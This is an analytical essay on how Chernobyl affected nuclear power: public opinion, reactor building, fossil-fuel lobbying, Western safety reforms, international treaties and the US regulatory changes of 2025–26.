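The longest comparable record comes from Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey. Franchino (2014), in *The divergent social attitudes toward nuclear energy across Europe*, analysed eleven of these surveys from 1978 to 2008, with more than 100,000 respondents. The share of Europeans who considered nuclear energy an unacceptable risk rose after Chernobyl, then fell gradually over the next twenty years. Five years after the accident, opinion had returned to its earlier level in some countries but not in others. Opinion still differed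 more between countries than it had before 1986.

Franchino's results also support a version of the inoculation effect. In countries that have or once had nuclear power, people in the political centre changed their views most after accidents, while those on the left and right, who held stronger opinions, changed less. France was again the exception, where the left's anti-nuclear views were the least stable. Each survey questioned different people, so these comparisons are between similar groups, not the same individuals over time.

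National polls show large recoveries in support for nuclear power, though some are exaggerated by a low starting point. Swedish support rose from 12 per cent in 1986 to 50 per cent in 2005, but 1986 was the year of Chernobyl, when support was unusually low. Finnish support rose by 21 points over a similar period, to 45 per cent in 2003. Across the European Union, opponents still outnumbered supporters in the mid-2000s, by 37 to 20 per cent, with 36 per cent holding balanced views.

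By then it was hard to separate the effect of Chernobyl on opinion from the effect of later events. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found that people in countries with reactors viewed nuclear power more favourably, but it could not tell whether having reactors increased public support or public support had allowed the reactors to be built. People in a country that gave up nuclear power after 1986 may have stayed hostile to it partly because their country had given it up.

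### Recovery to 2026

Support for nuclear power in Western Europe made its fastest recovery on record in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. *A return to grace for nuclear power in European public opinion* (Brugidou and Bouillet, 2023) found that in a single year support rose by 18 points in Italy, 15 in Germany, 14 in Britain, 13 in Spain and 12 in Belgium. The paper attributes this to the cost of energy and Europe's dependence on Russian gas. Support for coal-fired power grew even faster in proportion, so Europeans probably turned to nuclear power because they wanted electricity, not because they had decided that reactors were safer.

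American support has also risen and fallen with energy prices. Since 1994, Gallup has asked whether people favour nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity. Support peaked at 62 per cent in 2010 and then fell to 44 per cent. The Fukushima accident in Japan happened during that fall, but Gallup thought cheap oil and gas were a likelier cause than fear of accidents. By March 2025 support was back at 61 per cent, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Unusually, support has recovered in both parties. The Pew Research Center found that since 2020 support for building more nuclear power had grown by 15 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans.

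People also seem less afraid of the plants themselves. Bisconti's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2021) reports that 35 per cent of Americans rated nuclear plants as safe in 1984, two years before Chernobyl, compared with 57 per cent in 2021. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) reports that worries about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018. Its headline result, that 81 per cent think it important to use nuclear power alongside wind and solar, is weaker evidence, because the question mentioned affordable electricity and two energy sources more popular than nuclear. In Britain, Sustainability Online's *UK consumers favour nuclear over solar and wind as future energy source* (2026) reports an August 2026 poll in which nuclear power came first among energy sources to prioritise, with 21 per cent against 19 for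 solar, though a lead that small could easily be chance.

Reluctance to live near a reactor has lasted longer. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a record 46 per cent of Americans wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53 per cent opposed a plant in their own area. Local opposition had fallen from 73 per cent just after Chernobyl and 63 per cent in 2005, but it was still above the 45 per cent recorded in 1976, before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The comparison with 1976 is rough because the current question offers a range of answers from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose".

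## Did the accident slow the building of reactors?

Chernobyl stopped or delayed planned reactors in several Western European countries, but the worldwide slowdown in nuclear building had begun almost ten years earlier. According to Scientific American, about 20 new reactors a year were coming into service before the accident, and only about four a year by 1991. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* counts 420 reactors in operation in 1989 and only 443 thirty years later. Researchers disagree about how much of the slowdown Chernobyl caused.

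### The CIA's forecasts

Four weeks after the explosion, the CIA's *European Review* (1986), dated 23 May, assessed country by country how the public reaction would affect Europe's nuclear programmes. It predicted delays in Italy, the Netherlands and Britain, and almost no effect in France.

In Italy, the government had already postponed two projects indefinitely, in Lombardy and Puglia, and the town chosen for the next plant had asked the national electricity company to wait for new safety standards. Most parties in the governing coalition still supported nuclear power, but Prime Minister Craxi's Socialists wanted a referendum.

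In a November 1987 referendum, Italians voted by large majorities to abolish the government's power to choose a plant site when local councils would not agree to one, payments to councils that accepted a plant, and the electricity company's right to join nuclear projects abroad. None of the questions was about closing a plant, but politicians took the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and Italy shut its last reactors in 1990. The CIA had expected Italy only to delay its new plants.

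The Dutch parliament postponed an upcoming debate on sites for two new plants until experts had analysed the accident. The Labour leader, Joop den Uyl, promised to cancel the plants if he won the election on 21 May. Prime Minister Lubbers privately told the American ambassador that support had also fallen badly among the Christian Democrats, his own party. Lubbers stayed in power, but the Netherlands never built the plants.

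Finland had been considering a third Soviet reactor. The CIA thought Finland might drop the idea, and it did. According to Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, Finland next started building a reactor in 2005.

The CIA's forecast for Britain was largely wrong. The agency expected Sizewell B, a new reactor on the Suffolk coast, to stall along with the rest of the British programme. Margaret Thatcher's government approved it in March 1987, less than a year after the accident, and it began producing electricity in 1995. Ministers had planned several more like it but halted the plans in 1989, when preparations to privatise the electricity industry revealed how much nuclear power cost.

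The forecast for France was right. The CIA noted that the country depended on nuclear power, trusted its own engineers and wanted to sell reactors abroad, which gave its government little reason to publicise the dangers. France later brought more than a dozen additional reactors into service.

### Slow effects in West Germany and Sweden

The CIA expected the accident to affect elections in West Germany. The Social Democrats, then in opposition, had pledged to campaign on nuclear power in that June's election in the state of Lower Saxony. Their candidate, Gerhard Schröder, said he would treat the vote as a referendum on the industry's future there. Nine days before the vote, Chancellor Helmut Kohl created a federal environment ministry responsible for reactor safety. Schröder narrowly lost the election.

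In August 1986 the Social Democrats adopted a policy of ending nuclear power within ten years, but Kohl won the national election the following January. The policy took effect only after Schröder became chancellor in 1998, in coalition with the Greens, and agreed a phase-out with the electricity companies in 2000. Later governments extended the deadline, then shortened it after the Fukushima accident. Germany switched off its last three reactors in 2023 (Fortune, *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again*, 2026). All three had started up after Chernobyl, in 1988 and 1989.

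Sweden had already decided to give up nuclear power when the accident happened. In 1980, after Three Mile Island, it held a referendum that led to a plan to close all 12 of its reactors by 2010. The government reaffirmed the plan in 1986 and promised to review its whole energy programme. Parliament later scheduled the first two closures for the mid-1990s, but dropped that schedule in 1991. Denmark had demanded the closure of Barsebäck, a Swedish plant within sight of Copenhagen, and Sweden shut the plant's two reactors in 1999 and 2005. The other ten Swedish reactors were still running in 2010.

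In Switzerland, which the CIA did not cover, voters backed a ten-year moratorium on new plants in a 1990 referendum, while existing plants continued to operate (Prokip, 2020, *Anniversary of Chernobyl Finds European Nuclear Power at a Crossroad*). Apart from Italy, these countries mostly gave up reactors they had not yet started building and kept the ones they had. This fits the 1986 polls, in which many people who had turned against nuclear power opposed only new plants.

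The CIA expected much less change in Eastern Europe, where governments were short of energy and environmental groups had almost no influence. Even in Ukraine, six new reactors began operating between 1986 and 1990, according to Prokip. The Ukrainian parliament then voted for a five-year moratorium on expansion but cancelled it in 1993.

### The study by Makarin, Qian and Wang

The most ambitious attempt to measure the overall effect also found a large difference between democracies and other countries. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, used IAEA records for the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear power plant. For each country and year, they calculated how much the number of operating reactors had changed. They then estimated an equation of this form:

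yearly change in reactors = β × (1 after Chernobyl, 0 before) + controls + country constant + error

The country constant accounts for some countries always building more than others. β is the difference between the years before and after the accident, adjusting for the controls. A β of −1 would mean that a typical country's total grew by one fewer reactor a year after Chernobyl than before.

| What the equation controls for | All 34 countries | 15 democracies | 19 other countries |
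|---|---|---|---|
| Country constants only | −0.30 | −0.70 | 0.01 |
| Also income per person | −0.68 | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Also each country's own long-term trend | −0.61 | −1.01 | −0.30 |

Growth fell by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year in the average democracy, and by at most 0.3 elsewhere. The classification is based on how democratic countries were in 1985, so India and Argentina count as democracies, while South Korea and Taiwan are in the other group with China and the Soviet bloc.

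The paper is a preliminary draft. Makarin lists it as awaiting a major revision in *Working Papers and Selected Work in Progress*, and EconPapers' *Details about Alexey Makarin* listed no newer version in November 2026.

*The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, nevertheless cited the draft for the claim that Chernobyl ended nuclear plant construction in the United States.

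### The role of fossil-fuel interests

Makarin and colleagues argue that coal, oil and gas interests used public fear of Chernobyl to turn politicians against nuclear power, a competitor. They tested this in the United States and Britain.

The US analysis matches votes in Congress on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014 with donations from fossil-fuel companies. It labels each bill as good or bad for the nuclear industry's costs and profits, and compares the same politician's votes at different times. Before Chernobyl, politicians who received more of this money were no more likely to vote against the nuclear industry's interests. After the accident they were more likely to do so, especially when the vote was close. Fossil-fuel companies also increased their donations, relative to other companies, by about 40 per cent in the 1986 election cycle and 49 per cent over the following decade.

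These increases barely pass the loosest usual test of statistical significance. Oil prices also collapsed in 1986, which gave oil companies other reasons to want allies in Congress. Few of the votes could have stopped a reactor. Of the 37 bills that the authors considered most important, 28 concerned international agreements or research budgets, and only seven concerned building, licensing or closing plants.

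The newspaper evidence covers the three largest dailies in each state, for six months before and after the accident. Papers that already carried twice as much fossil-fuel advertising as others increased their anti-nuclear articles by over 20 per cent more. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertising, so editors may have been protecting their existing income. But these papers may also have had more readers who worked in coal or oil.

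In Britain, miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour MPs. Thatcher's government had defeated a long miners' strike the year before Chernobyl and saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on coal. After the accident, these MPs each gave about one extra anti-nuclear speech every eight months, compared with other MPs. They did not talk more about hospitals or clean water, and MPs sponsored by other unions showed no similar change, so a general concern for public safety probably doesn't explain the extra speeches.

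This is good evidence that an interest group used the accident, as Birkland's theory of focusing events predicts, but weak evidence that the group stopped any reactors. The extra speeches began only in 1987, as an election approached, and the government approved Sizewell B that same year. Parliament also rarely voted on nuclear power.

### Could Chernobyl have caused so large a drop?

The first problem with the headline estimate is its timing. Reactors often take a decade to plan and build, so most of those that started up in the late 1980s had been ordered in the 1970s. If Chernobyl had stopped all new orders at once, start-ups would have fallen mainly in the 1990s. Yet Makarin and colleagues find a sharp break at the time of the accident.

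Delays to half-built plants could have slowed growth sooner. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier summary of the research, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. But a delayed reactor still adds to the total once it opens, so delays alone cannot explain decades of low growth.

The American case is weaker still, because utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before the accident. The number of American reactors rose from 90 in 1985, by the draft's own count from IAEA data, to 104 in 2005, according to Scientific American, although the draft states that it "fully stopped growing" after Chernobyl. Utilities had ordered the added reactors by 1973. One of them, Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee, took 23 years to build and opened in 1996.

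Some accounts make the opposite mistake. Csereklyei repeats a claim that only one American reactor was finished after Three Mile Island, which contradicts the steep rise in the IAEA data for the early 1980s.

A more basic problem is that the study has no comparison group of countries that Chernobyl did not affect. Every country heard about the accident within days, so the estimated effect of Chernobyl also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the mid-1980s and that the study's controls miss. For example, Csereklyei describes how Saudi Arabia raised its oil output from 2 million to 6 million barrels a day starting in 1985, which lowered prices and made alternatives to oil less urgent.

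Countries outside the democratic group are a poor substitute because their economies were so different. Soviet-bloc governments controlled energy prices, so the 1970s shocks that cut electricity demand in the West had little effect there, and the bloc later collapsed.

The estimate is also so large that it is hard to believe. By extending earlier trends, the authors calculate that the United States would have had 173 more reactors without Chernobyl. With the 104 it had in 2005, that makes 277, more than half of the 500 that Scientific American estimates would generate all the electricity Americans use. Utilities that had stopped ordering reactors would have had to start again on an enormous scale.

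Chernobyl may still have prevented a smaller recovery in the United States. Without the accident, some utilities might have returned to nuclear power in the 1990s, but nobody can know how many reactors they would have ordered. This is a reasonable argument for some effect, but it does not justify a figure of 173.

### The cost in air pollution

Makarin and colleagues used the same estimate to calculate that the slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life through air pollution. Using satellite measurements from 2001 onwards, they found that haze over the nearest city fell by more than 15 per cent after a nuclear plant opened, which they converted into about 816,000 years of life saved per plant. They then multiplied this by 389 missing reactors, based on a fall of 0.301 reactors a year in each of 34 countries over 38 years.

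The authors warn against taking the result literally. Their pollution data begin fifteen years after the accident, and they could not estimate the benefit of having fewer reactors that might melt down. They also appear to have multiplied an effect per plant by a number of reactors, although many plants have several reactors. The direction is plausible, since countries that did not build reactors often burned more coal, but the total depends on the doubtful figure of 389.

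Caution about new reactors can also make the existing ones riskier. After Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years relative to other countries, because utilities kept old plants running and built few new ones. Older plants and older designs have more accidents, according to the paper's analysis of incident records.

### Two other estimates

Csereklyei studied 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and measured the capacity of reactors under construction. This is a better measure of the effect on decisions than the number in operation, because it responds sooner. Chernobyl had a significant negative effect worldwide, while Three Mile Island did not. In some groups of countries, the effect of Chernobyl wore off after ten to thirty years. But construction starts had already fallen significantly from 1977 onwards.

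*Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann, 2011) covered 123 countries from 1965 to 2000, including many that had never built a reactor. It found that major accidents substantially reduced the chance that a country would build one, especially in democracies and in countries new to nuclear power. In *Nuclear Inertia* (2011), written a few weeks after the Fukushima accident, Fuhrmann noted that many countries had cancelled or stalled their plans after Chernobyl. But the data suggested it was premature to expect Fukushima to substantially reduce reactor building.

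The two studies differ on Three Mile Island, which had a significant effect in Fuhrmann's tests. Both could be right, because they measured different things. An accident might discourage countries new to nuclear power without much changing how much established nuclear countries build. Both studies also compare years before and after an accident, so they share some of the larger study's weaknesses. Still, all three found that Chernobyl reduced building, so it probably had some effect.

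### The case that costs mattered more

Nuclear power was in economic trouble well before either accident. Hultman and Koomey found that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island. Demand was slowing, and high interest rates made expensive plants harder to finance. American utilities had also chosen many different designs, each of which needed its own licence. Some plants cost ten times their original budget.

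Costs remained a problem long after 1986. In *Prospects for Nuclear Power*, Davis (2011) considered high construction costs a key obstacle to any revival. When American utilities started new reactors in Georgia, the estimated cost rose from $14 billion to $23 billion during construction, and the project continued only with federal support.

Csereklyei found that interest rates, inflation and national income had no significant effect on construction, which complicates this explanation. But those are only indirect measures of what a reactor costs to build.

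Cost and public opposition are also hard to separate. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Protesters can delay a project, and regulators can change the requirements halfway through. Stricter safety standards raise costs too, and a country that builds few plants has fewer workers who know how to build them. Chernobyl could therefore have made reactors more expensive as well as less popular.

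The accident seems to have mattered most in countries that were still deciding whether to build new plants. Italy, the Netherlands and Finland were all doing so when it happened, and all three drew back. France had already committed itself to nuclear power, and American utilities had already stopped ordering reactors, so Chernobyl had less to change in either country. The CIA's survey lists about six planned plants in the three countries that drew back. Even if it missed many others, the total would be far below 389 reactors.

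### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Several governments have since abandoned the policies that followed Chernobyl. Belgium repealed its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025. The Italian government approved a draft law in 2025 to allow nuclear power again, almost four decades after the referendum. The Dutch government is again planning new reactors.

Energy security seems to have been the main reason. An energy consultant quoted by Fortune in April 2026 said that the pandemic and the gas shortage caused by the war in Ukraine had exposed Europe's dependence on gas and strengthened France's plan to run its existing plants for as long as possible. Germany has kept to its phase-out, despite some talk of a revival.

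Changing the law does not quickly produce electricity. Five of Belgium's seven reactors had closed by the end of 2025, and Italy has had none in operation since 1990. Finland started building again in 2005, earlier than the others, but its new reactor did not begin regular production until 2023.

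## Which safety reforms followed?

Most Western countries kept their existing reactors after Chernobyl and had to decide how to make them safer. Regulators could change the rules for plants in their own country, and owners had to comply or lose their licences. Governments could sign treaties that required them to warn and report to one another but carried no penalties. Engineers and operators could change their own practices, mostly under pressure from colleagues at other plants.

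### The American review

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects commercial reactors in the United States, had already rewritten many of its rules after Three Mile Island. It had required better operator training and evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles of a plant, and had stationed at least two of its own inspectors at every site.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff then spent three years studying what Chernobyl meant for American regulation. *Implications of the Accident at Chernobyl for Safety Regulation*, published in April 1989, concluded that no regulation needed immediate change. The staff had checked whether each cause of the accident could arise in an American plant. In American reactors, steam in the core generally lowers the power instead of raising it. The plants had containments, and the rules already covered unusual tests and disabling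 safety systems. The staff left the evacuation zone at ten miles, partly because they thought the pattern of Chernobyl's release was peculiar to its reactor type, the RBMK. Only one licensed commercial reactor in the United States, Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, used graphite, as the RBMK did. It was cooled by helium, and its owner was about to close it.

This was mostly sound engineering, but the staff relied on the 1986 accounts of the accident, which mainly blamed the operators. They also left out the Department of Energy's reactors, which the commission did not regulate. These included the N Reactor at Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium for weapons and was the American plant most like Chernobyl. It used graphite and water, as the RBMK did, and had no conventional containment. In the strongest American response to the accident, the department shut it down for safety work in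 January 1987 and never restarted it.

For commercial reactors, the review led mainly to research. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Summary of Chernobyl Followup Research Activities* (1992) lists 23 tasks, of which 19 were limited adjustments to existing projects. Only three began as a direct result of the review. They dealt with sudden power surges, the risks of running at low power, and staff who break procedures. For the third, researchers screened more than 1,200 American incident reports from 1984 to 1988 and found 707 cases in which a failure to follow procedures had played a part. Such failures were therefore not peculiar to the Soviet Union, though the figure does not measure how common they were in normal operation. Inspectors also found that many plants had still not fully adopted the emergency procedures required after Three Mile Island.

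In a timeline, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now credits Chernobyl with strengthening American emergency preparedness and radiation protection. That seems to overstate the accident's effect, since the ten-mile emergency planning zone did not change and the agency had already begun revising its radiation limits after Three Mile Island.

### Seabrook and Shoreham

State governors did more in response to Chernobyl than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did. The commission's 1980 evacuation rule relied on state and local officials to help write the plans, and the commission had not expected any to refuse. A governor who refused could keep a finished reactor from opening.

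The Seabrook plant was in New Hampshire, but its ten-mile emergency planning zone included six towns in Massachusetts. In September 1986 the Massachusetts governor, Michael Dukakis, declined to submit emergency plans for them. A history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributes this decision largely to Chernobyl. Dukakis (1987) based his own explanation, in *Testimony Presented by Governor Michael S. Dukakis Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, on local conditions. He said that the Massachusetts part of the zone held up to 200,000 people in the beach season, that the roads were narrow, and that the old wooden cottages would give little shelter from radiation. He compared licensing the plant anyway to removing lifeboats from the Titanic to make the voyage profitable.

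The dispute over the Shoreham plant on Long Island began before the Chernobyl accident. A White House memo by Roberts (1986), in *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, records that Suffolk County was refusing to take part in an evacuation exercise that January. On 15 May, less than three weeks after the explosion, the New York governor, Mario Cuomo, asked the commission to end the licensing proceedings. Cuomo (1986) based the request on earlier studies and on a recent televised admission by President Reagan's chief of staff, Donald Regan, a former Long Island resident, that the area could not be evacuated. The letter does not mention Chernobyl, but according to NIRS's *Governor Cuomo's schizophrenic nuclear policies*, when Cuomo was asked that summer about the future of nuclear power, he replied that it "is Chernobyl".

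In Ohio, Governor Richard Celeste withdrew support for the evacuation plans of two more plants, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Evacuation plans stymie A-plant builders* reported that October. Seabrook and Shoreham had each cost more than $4 billion, and the delay at Seabrook was adding $50 million a month.

The commission responded by weakening the states' veto. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Acts to Bypass Local Veto of A-Plants* describes a February 1987 proposal to license reactors based on evacuation plans written by their owners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History of Emergency Preparedness* dates the final rule to the same year. The commission reasoned that in a real emergency, officials who had refused to plan would still do their best to protect people. In 1988 Reagan also signed an order that let federal officials write the plans.

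Seabrook got its licence, but Shoreham ran only at very low power before its owner agreed with the state not to operate it, in return for concessions. Chernobyl helped stop one American reactor, although local opposition might have stopped it anyway. The accident also contributed to a dispute that ended with a looser federal rule on emergency planning.

### Filters in West Germany

West Germany made physical changes to its reactors. The government began a safety review of the country's plants after the accident, and the IAEA reported that the first investigations were complete by June 1986. Late that year, the country's reactor safety commission recommended a new device, the filtered vent.

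A containment can fail if a melting core fills it with more steam and gas than it can hold. A filtered vent releases some of the gas before that happens and catches much of the radioactive material in it. In the Siemens version, which Eckardt and Heinrich describe in *Filtered Containment Venting System*, the gas passes through a liquid scrubber and then a metal-fibre filter. All West German plants, and those in most other European countries, either had such systems or were due to get them. Prohaska, in *Containment Filtered Venting*, describes a similar programme in Switzerland, where the vents generally had to handle the steam produced by 1 per cent of the reactor's full heat output.

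Chernobyl was not solely responsible for the reforms, because engineers had worried about core meltdowns since Three Mile Island. But American and German regulators responded to it differently. American officials followed the European work on filters, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not plan a separate project on them in response to Chernobyl. German regulators had the same reasons to think their reactors were safer than an RBMK, yet they decided that a containment structure might not be enough.

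### Two treaties in five months

The Soviet silence of April 1986 led to the fastest reform. At a summit in Tokyo in early May, the leaders of the seven largest Western economies urged Moscow to provide information. In a speech on 14 May, Gorbachev accused the West of exploiting the accident but also supported better international arrangements for warning and assistance. Experts met at the IAEA in July, and the agency's member states adopted two conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

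The first is on early notification. The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) applies when an accident releases, or may release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. It requires a government to tell the IAEA and the countries at risk immediately what happened, when and where. The government must then pass on what it knows about the cause, the material released, the weather, the radiation readings and the steps it is taking to protect people. It must also keep a contact point available at all hours.

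Under the second convention, a country facing an emergency may ask others for experts or equipment. Those countries must promptly say whether they can help, but they do not have to help.

In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018), Stephen Burns, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explained why the talks went so quickly. The negotiators had drafts to work from, because the IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines on both subjects after Three Mile Island. They also avoided the question of how safe reactors should be, which could have led to an argument about Soviet designs. And they left the wording loose. Burns quotes another nuclear lawyer, Carlton Stoiber, who complained that the conventions were full of "weasel words".

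The main weakness of the notification treaty is that the country where an accident happens judges whether it could matter to other countries. Any US–China channel for AI incidents would face the same problem. The treaty sets no penalty for keeping quiet, and a government can opt out of binding arbitration and the International Court of Justice. It does not cover nuclear weapons, so reporting an accident with one is voluntary. Burns wonders whether the Soviet Union would have reported Chernobyl even if the treaty had been in force. The treaty would at least have made the silence a breach, giving other governments a definite ground for complaint, though Sweden would still have needed its own detectors to learn of the accident.

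The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 132 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, and four international organisations as members of the treaty.

Compensation took much longer. The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the two existing treaties on nuclear liability, and victims abroad had little chance of winning an enforceable judgment in a Soviet court. West Germany prepared to compensate its own people for losses that the IAEA put at several hundred million marks. A 1988 protocol linked the two treaties, but governments didn't agree on changes to one until 1997 or sign changes to the other until 2004.

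### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Governments did not return to the safety of the reactors themselves until the Soviet bloc was collapsing. The European Community proposed a conference in 1990, and in June 1994 representatives of 84 countries adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety. In *International convention on nuclear safety*, Jankowitsch and Flakus, who both worked for the IAEA, called the convention the first international treaty to deal directly with the safety of nuclear power plants.

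Each member must have safety laws, a licensing system and inspectors with the power to suspend or revoke a licence. It must test its emergency plans and assess the safety of plants before and during operation. About every three years, it reports on these measures to the other members, who review the report and can ask questions.

The article on existing plants was the most obviously relevant to Soviet designs. Members must review old reactors, make all reasonably practicable improvements and, if that is not enough, plan to shut them down as soon as practically possible. But when choosing the date, a government may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects of closure. A country short of electricity could therefore keep a poor reactor running for years without clearly breaking the treaty.

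The convention covers only civil power plants on land, and it sets broad principles instead of detailed technical standards. Its drafters called it an "incentive" convention because they expected governments to improve their plants, knowing that other governments would read their reports. Critics called it toothless and compared it unfavourably with the international rules for aircraft and ships. Supporters replied that national systems differed too much for a single code, and some later assessments were more favourable. An attempt to toughen the convention after the Fukushima accident failed because some countries with older reactors resisted it, according to *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015). By then, countries with Soviet plants were no longer the only ones protecting old reactors.

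### Safety culture

The IAEA's advisers introduced the term "safety culture" in their first report on the accident, which the agency circulated in September 1986 as *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection*. They later defined it as the attitudes and habits of organisations and individuals that give safety the attention it deserves. An operator who stops a test because the reactor is behaving strangely shows a good safety culture, and so does a manager who does not punish the operator for the delay.

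At first the idea fitted the story of careless operators. When the advisers revised their account in 1992, they extended the criticism to the designers and regulators. They also concluded that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island, particularly the need to learn from experience at other plants (IAEA).

The United States had learned only recently, from Three Mile Island, that reactor operators need to hear about faults at other plants. The kind of valve that stuck open in that accident had already done so at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and at Beznau in Switzerland, where the operators recognised the problem in time. Davis-Besse's owner had reported the event to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the warning never properly reached Three Mile Island. Soviet designers had similarly known about the control rod flaw that contributed to the Chernobyl accident for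 three years before it happened.

After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from one plant to inspect another. Operators elsewhere followed only after Chernobyl, setting up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. WANO included both Soviet and Western operators and arranged similar inspections around the world. The Stanley Center, an American policy institute, considers WANO's reviews less compelling than those of the American institute, where good ratings bring rewards. Even so, WANO let Western engineers regularly inspect Soviet-designed plants, and let engineers from those plants inspect Western ones.

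### Money for Soviet-designed reactors

The Soviet Union modified its remaining RBMKs, including their control rods, after 1986. Outsiders could do little about its other reactors until the Cold War ended. In September 1990 the IAEA began examining the oldest model of the VVER, the other main Soviet reactor type. According to *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World*, the agency extended the work to newer VVERs and to RBMKs in 1992. By late 1994 it had reached international agreement on the main safety problems of every Soviet reactor type and ranked them by urgency.

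Western governments helped pay for repairs. The G7 countries agreed on an assistance programme in 1992, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development opened a fund for this work the following year. Money also gave them influence that the safety convention did not. Lithuania had to promise to close its two RBMKs to join the European Union, and it shut them in 2004 and 2009, with European funds helping to cover the cost.

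Much of the reform after Chernobyl dealt with Soviet reactors or with the flow of information between governments. That was reasonable, since the RBMK was the more dangerous design and Soviet silence had left other countries unprepared. It also suited Western governments and companies, which could support these reforms without admitting that their own plants needed expensive changes. The German filters are the main exception.

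### American rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders to expand nuclear power. Straight Arrow News' *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again* (2026) reports that the orders called for 300 gigawatts of new plants by 2050 and faster testing and licensing. One required an overhaul of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, on the grounds that it had "tried to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" without enough regard for the resulting domestic and geopolitical harm. Another aimed to have three new test reactors running by 4 July 2026. The geopolitical objection implies that caution itself can weaken a country against its rivals.

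In *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons*, Edwin Lyman (2026) argued that the United States was repeating faults it had once found in Soviet reactors. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has criticised the industry for decades. His main example is the Natrium, a reactor TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. It has no conventional containment, its power could rise very quickly in some accidents, and its liquid sodium coolant can burn. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved its construction in March 2026.

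The commission had opened the way for such designs in 2018, when it decided to accept "functional containment" for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. Applicants can rely on other features, such as tough fuel, to hold in radioactive material. Lyman objects that the case for these features rests largely on calculations, and that applicants can leave out accidents they consider too improbable. Soviet reviewers reasoned the same way when they dismissed the kind of power surge that destroyed Unit 4 and approved a reactor with only a partial containment.

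The industry responds that new designs need different protection. Developers of gas-cooled reactors, including X-energy, say the coating on their fuel particles makes a separate containment unnecessary. Lyman replies that X-energy's own analysis shows the fuel could exceed its maximum safe temperature by several hundred degrees. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, said the wider overhaul was meant to modernise the commission, not replace it.

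Lyman's comparison is stronger on how regulators reason than on how the reactors work. The sodium in a Natrium reactor is near atmospheric pressure, so high-pressure steam could not burst its core as it did the RBMK's. TerraPower also needs a separate licence to operate the plant. But in 1989 the commission's staff cited containment and the way steam lowers power in American reactors as reasons Chernobyl required no new rules. Neither reason applies to a sodium-cooled reactor without a containment, so its safety case needs other evidence.

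## Why did the accident lead to caution and not to a race?

The United States sped up its space program after Sputnik, but no Western country sped up its nuclear power program after Chernobyl, and several slowed down. The lack of a race and the caution may need separate explanations, because a country can decline to race and still carry on as before, as France roughly did.

Three possible explanations are mainly about why no race followed. Chernobyl revealed no Soviet lead for the West to catch up with. The superpowers competed in weapons and space, not in generating electricity. And relations were thawing, so when Soviet scientists gave a fairly frank account in Vienna that August, Western governments could treat the accident as a shared technical problem. Three other possible explanations are about why the West became more cautious. Fallout landed on Western soil, Western countries ran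 reactors of their own, and anti-nuclear movements and parties were ready to use the accident.

All six statements are roughly true, but each helps explain the caution only if events would have gone differently had it been false. An American weapons reactor provides the best test of several of them.

### Nothing to catch up with

Sputnik alarmed Americans because Soviet engineers had done something Americans could not yet do, whereas Chernobyl was a Soviet engineering failure. WTOP's *From the Archives* (2016), a reprint of a 1986 American magazine report, says the accident exposed how backward some Soviet technology was. It also says the accident badly damaged Gorbachev, who had been courting European opinion on nuclear arms and promoting Soviet technical progress. A government that shared this view had no reason to order a crash programme of reactor building.

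A country might still speed up after a rival's accident, to win the rival's customers. Western reactor builders had that chance when Finland dropped its plan for a third Soviet reactor, but the accident had put Finns off new reactors in general.

Another reason to race against a careless rival is to get control of a dangerous technology before the rival does more damage with it. This reason didn't apply to power stations, because another reactor in Bavaria would have given West Germany no influence over the reactors in Ukraine. The nearest thing to a strategic disadvantage of caution was that a country with fewer reactors might import more gas, some of it Soviet. The Reagan administration had complained about that risk in 1982, but Western European governments mostly accepted it until 2022.

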